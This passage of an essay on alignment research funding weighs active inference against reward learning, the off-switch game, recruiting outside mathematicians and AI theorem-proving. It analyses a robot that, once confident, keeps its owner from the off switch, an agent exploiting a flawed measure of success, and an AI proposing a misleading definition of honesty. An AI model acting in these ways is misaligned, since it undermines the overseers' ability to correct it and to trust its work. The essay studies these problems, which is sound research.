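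Da Costa and colleagues describe a multi-agent version, pointing out that the bacteria in a person's gut are broadly aligned with the person without having any model of them. Some simulations suggest that populations of active-inference agents may come to share the same model and preferences, though perhaps only over evolutionary timescales. But if people and machines came to want the same things because the people changed, that would count as a success in the simulations, while *Constructive Alignment* would treat it as a possible failure.

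### A new foundation or a new vocabulary

Holtman observes that researchers have often called on AI to extend or abandon its model of intelligence. Most of these calls were about making machines more capable, and more recent ones have been about alignment. A framework that restates a familiar problem in new terms can be useful, but to count as a new foundation it should correctly predict something that existing theories don't. Computational mechanics did this on a small scale when it predicted a fractal in a transformer's activations.

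Much of active inference translates easily into reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues note that one can treat the logarithm of a preferred probability as a reward. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat expected free energy as the negative of a value function, which reinforcement learning uses to estimate future reward. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on the AICON method, likewise matches active inference's prior preferences to AICON's goal function.

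The translation isn't perfect, because an active-inference agent tries to match a distribution, whereas a reward maximiser tries to get as much reward as it can. Suppose the care-home machine's prior gives a smile a probability of 90% instead of 99%. Better care, with smiles on 78% of calls, now has a risk of 0.06, while coaching, with smiles on every call, has a risk of 0.11. The machine chooses better care because the risk is lower, even though its preference is still about smiles. A reward maximiser whose reward was the logarithm of the same probabilities would choose coaching. This difference fits Da Costa and colleagues' claim that active inference makes agents cautious.

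It is also fragile, because the machine goes back to coaching once the preferred probability of a smile rises above about 92%. A machine whose prior gave his comfort a probability of 90% would rank keeping him comfortable 90% of the time above keeping him comfortable all of the time. Machine-learning researchers can get a similar effect by adding a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning, and RLHF often includes one for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

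A convincing experiment would give three agents the same information and the same flawed measure of success. One would use active inference, one would maximise reward, and one would maximise reward with a penalty of this kind. If the active-inference agent exploited the flaw less than the other two, by an amount its designers had calculated beforehand, the theory would have added something machine learning lacked. If the agent with the penalty did just as well, active inference would be a useful way to think about the penalty but not a new foundation for alignment. AXIOM's success at arcade games doesn't settle this, because a high score in those games is what its designers wanted.

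## Whether recruiting outsiders follows from the need for new ideas

A funder who accepts that some unsolved alignment problems are decisive (premise 1) and that solving them takes new concepts (premise 2) doesn't have to recruit outsiders. She could instead give machine-learning researchers several years to work on theory, or fund AI systems that prove theorems.

### Machine-learning researchers who turn to theory

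In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed the off-switch game, a model of why a robot might not disable its off switch. All four worked in artificial intelligence or robotics, and Abbeel later co-wrote the 2020 paper that made diffusion models practical.

The robot in the game doesn't know exactly what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the plan and lets her switch it off, she will do so when the plan is bad, so proposing it is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if she can switch it off.

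This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 to a robot that is 60% sure the plan is good. To a robot that is 95% sure, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting at once is worth 9, so it does better by keeping her away from the switch. The game doesn't solve the shutdown problem, but it introduced the new idea that uncertainty about a person's goals can make a machine accept correction.

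Yoshua Bengio, a second example, spent decades on neural networks before he turned to safety. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. If it read "the diamond is in the vault" in a text, it would treat this as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true. That is close to what an honest reporter in the vault problem has to do. Nobody has yet shown that training would produce a system whose estimate tracks the truth rather than what a well-informed person would believe.

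These examples count heavily against the strongest claim, that we won't find the missing concepts without outsiders. An advocate of outsiders can reply that neither idea has solved its problem, and that two examples chosen after the fact are no better as evidence than a list of famous outsiders. Machine learning also has so many researchers that a few good theorists among them wouldn't show that the typical one is a promising recruit. This is fair, but most of those researchers have never tried alignment theory, and we don't know how many of those who tried have failed.

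The off-switch game also suggests that alignment researchers could get outside ideas more cheaply by learning them themselves. Its central tool comes from game theory, and the researchers learned it without anyone recruiting an economist, much as Sutton and Barto took ideas from psychology. A funder who wants more theory could pay people already in the field to spend time away from training models, which might work well if Resolution's founders are right to blame the workplace.

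### Years of learning and few judges

Newcomers take time to become useful, and the pivot penalty suggests that their first papers will often disappoint. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* from a month-long, full-time course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. A month is probably enough for a physicist to learn what a learning coefficient is and do exercises with it, but it is much too short to find out which approaches several groups have already tried and dropped.

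Newcomers also need someone to tell them when they are going wrong. Suppose 50 people can judge theoretical work on alignment, and each can spare four hours a week for it. If each newcomer needs five of those hours a week, the field can train 40 newcomers at a time, or 20 a year if training takes two years, regardless of funding. These numbers are invented, but Refine ran into the same limit with one regular mentor for five participants.

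Novelty alone is a poor guide for judging ideas. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Franke and colleagues in which carpenters, roofers and inline skaters suggested improvements to safety equipment for their own activity and for the others. Each group's ideas were more novel when the equipment was for another group's activity. But a roofer's novel idea for knee pads still has to protect a skater who falls. A skater can check that in an afternoon, while nobody can test a new definition of honesty for AI that quickly.

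One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks the trouble is worse than a shortage of teachers. In his experience, people rarely keep making progress on a large unresolved question for years, and he doesn't know how to get them to. Another participant says that many problems in agent foundations are either too hard or not properly defined. An example is the counterlogical, a statement about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. Logic provides no such situation to study, so somebody has to decide what properties counterlogicals ought to have before anyone can prove things about them. A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these problems agrees.

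A funder can avoid some of this by not asking newcomers to learn the whole field. Scott Aaronson, the complexity theorist who spent two years at OpenAI, now runs a group at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he hopes it will be "a sort of 'consulting shop'" to which alignment researchers can bring their theoretical problems. The theorists would then supply techniques for problems that insiders have chosen. This works when the insiders can state their problem, so it does little for counterlogicals.

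### When a small bet on outsiders pays

Even if alignment needs rare ideas, outsiders may not be the people most likely to have them. If each machine-learning researcher has an 8% chance of finding the missing concept, each outsider has a 2% chance, and the chances are independent, a funder should fill every post with a machine-learning researcher, whether there are five posts or five hundred. Replacing any of those researchers with an outsider would lower the chance that somebody succeeds.

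A small bet on outsiders can pay if insiders tend to fail together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the missing concept is one that machine-learning training helps people find. In that case each insider has a 10% chance of finding it and outsiders have none. There is a 20% chance that it takes tools from elsewhere, and then each outsider has a 10% chance and insiders have none. Taken one at a time, insiders still have an 8% chance and outsiders 2%. With n insiders and m outsiders, the chance that somebody finds the concept is

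0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ).

| Posts | Insiders | Outsiders | Chance that somebody finds the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 52.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 70.3% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 65.1% |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 78.8% |
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 90.3% |

A funder with 10 posts should hire no outsiders. With 20 posts, she should hire about three, because the last few insiders would mostly be searching where the others have already looked. Splitting the 20 posts evenly would be worse than hiring no outsiders. With 40 posts, about a third should go to outsiders. The right number depends on how many people the whole field employs, so a small funder in a large field should count everyone else's posts as well as her own.

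The result depends on both the outsiders' chances and their cost. If learning the field takes so long that each outsider's chance is 5% instead of 10%, the funder with 20 posts does slightly better by hiring only insiders. Academic mathematicians usually earn far less than machine-learning researchers at companies. If an outsider costs half as much as an insider, the funder with ten posts can replace one insider with two outsiders, which raises her chance from 52.1% to 52.8%. Mentoring would use up some of that saving.

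Irving and Lau rely on this portfolio argument, which holds even if the average outsider is less likely to succeed. Alignment is young enough that insiders may still have directions left to explore, but they have concentrated on a few approaches, so another researcher on a popular one may add little.

The argument does require outsiders to keep pursuing different ideas after they join the field. If they come to share the field's tastes, as Wentworth fears, the funder who hired 17 insiders and three outsiders will soon have three people doing similar work to the other 17 with less experience. Xu and colleagues provide loosely related evidence from a study of 7,106 researchers who had published on language models. They defined outsiders as those who apply the models in fields such as medicine or psychology but don't build them. After taking up language models, these outsiders moved towards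 applied work. They weren't trying to do alignment theory, but their example suggests that contact with a powerful new tool can draw people towards using it, so a funder who wants theory may have to ask for it explicitly.

### Theory from AI systems

In 2026 AI systems became very good at a large part of what theorists do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

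The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000. If theorists could state an alignment problem as precisely as these 4,000, trying an AI system on it first would cost very little compared with such a grant.

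There is now a plausible example of a language model producing a new idea. One of OpenAI's October results is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient program can do better than certain known approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read it that night. In messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof introduces a completely new code (a redundant way of writing information, so that a few spot checks reveal errors) and calls the construction "some alien craziness". Early in 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept.

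An AI system that can draw on the tools of every field could make outsiders much less valuable when their contribution is to bring a tool from one field to a problem in another. In another reaction from Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be more different. Wentworth hopes physicists will bring tools to alignment in the same way, and this is how the crystallographer and Thornley succeeded. A machine-learning researcher can now ask an AI system whether anything in economics or statistical physics resembles her problem.

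All of these successes began with a problem that somebody had already stated. Subhash Khot posed the unique games conjecture in 2002, and it guided much research for more than 20 years before anyone could prove it. He won a major prize in 2014, largely for posing it. If the hard part of alignment is stating the problem correctly, a machine that proves theorems will help only after somebody has done so.

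Mathematicians treat the two skills as different. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reports Tsimerman's view that solving problems is nearly all of mathematical research. He said that if somebody proved a general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, his main research area would disappear and everyone in it would have to find new problems, which he described as disorienting and exhausting. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians' work to shift from producing theorems towards judgement, vision and understanding. As mathematicians, they have an interest in there being work left for mathematicians to do, but Moshkovitz, whose main problem had just been solved by a machine, imagines a similar future. She thinks mathematics could be heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

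There is less evidence on whether AI systems can find good statements. The clearest example from alignment is Math for AI Safety, a public collection of problems that its founder, the mathematician Lionel Levine, announced in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. While he was writing a survey to interest mathematicians in the subject, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight research agendas. So AI systems can already write many alignment problems, but it is much harder to tell whether any of them is the right problem. A good test would be whether solving one changes how somebody trains or checks a model, but the collection is too new for that.

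Figures from the AI companies don't settle this either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI systems do themselves. By its estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI systems had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a six-level scale. The AI counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise, so a person still sets the task. No task reached the top level, at which the AI works entirely on its own.

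The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the top level may not stay empty for long. An AI system could also help people find the right statement without proposing it, for example by acting as the breaker in ARC's game. These models are good at finding counterexamples, which account for 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. With an AI breaker, a researcher could test and discard many definitions in a day, if the definitions were precise enough to refute.

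Letting AI systems supply the theory of how to control them has a further difficulty. A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted. Leech and colleagues raise this about OpenAI's results, and in mathematics experts can settle it by reading the statement carefully. In alignment, a system might propose a definition of honesty that a human simulator also satisfies, together with a flawless proof that some training method achieves it. Readers would have to notice the mistake in the definition themselves. This is a reason to keep people who are good at criticising definitions, including philosophers, even if AI systems take over the proofs.

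### Mathematicians looking for other work

The same results may have made outsiders easier to recruit. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions and published their findings in October 2026. They asked respondents how their chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months. About 70% said it had fallen, and only 9% said it had risen, the latter figure according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). About 77% felt less motivated to do research. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, so morale may have fallen further since.

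Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their career plans, but only 8% had decided to. The respondents were volunteers, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, cites a count of about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics in the United States. If 8% of one year's graduates changed course, that would be about 160 people. Even a tenth of them would be a noticeable addition to alignment theory, since Resolution wants only 40 to 80 staff.

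Some mathematicians and theorists are already moving into alignment. Murfet and Tsimerman are the best-known cases. Aaronson has begun teaching a course on alignment theory, and in *Theory and AI Alignment* he said he was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. These are signs of interest, but nobody seems to have counted how many people have moved.

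Other mathematicians are going to AI companies for different reasons. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the mathematician who started the discussion says that some of the best in the field are joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction risk for five minutes. He finds it much easier to talk colleagues out of joining than to get them to work on alignment, and he estimates that he has persuaded about 20 people he knows to take the risk seriously. Not all mathematicians want to leave the field, either. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their 2026 congress and was surprised that many were optimistic.

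A larger supply would lower the cost of a bet on outsiders. In the invented example, that was enough to make the bet worthwhile for a funder with ten posts. But the mathematicians with the most reason to leave are those who loved solving problems that somebody else had stated, because AI systems are now good at that. Funders who want people to state new problems would have to select for that ability, and a mathematician's publications may not reveal much about it. Etingof and Gerovitch recommend that mathematics departments stop treating papers as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on long conversations, talks and collaborative work. A funder of alignment theory could do the same, for example by giving applicants a vague problem and a week with an AI system, then asking them to defend the definition they came up with.
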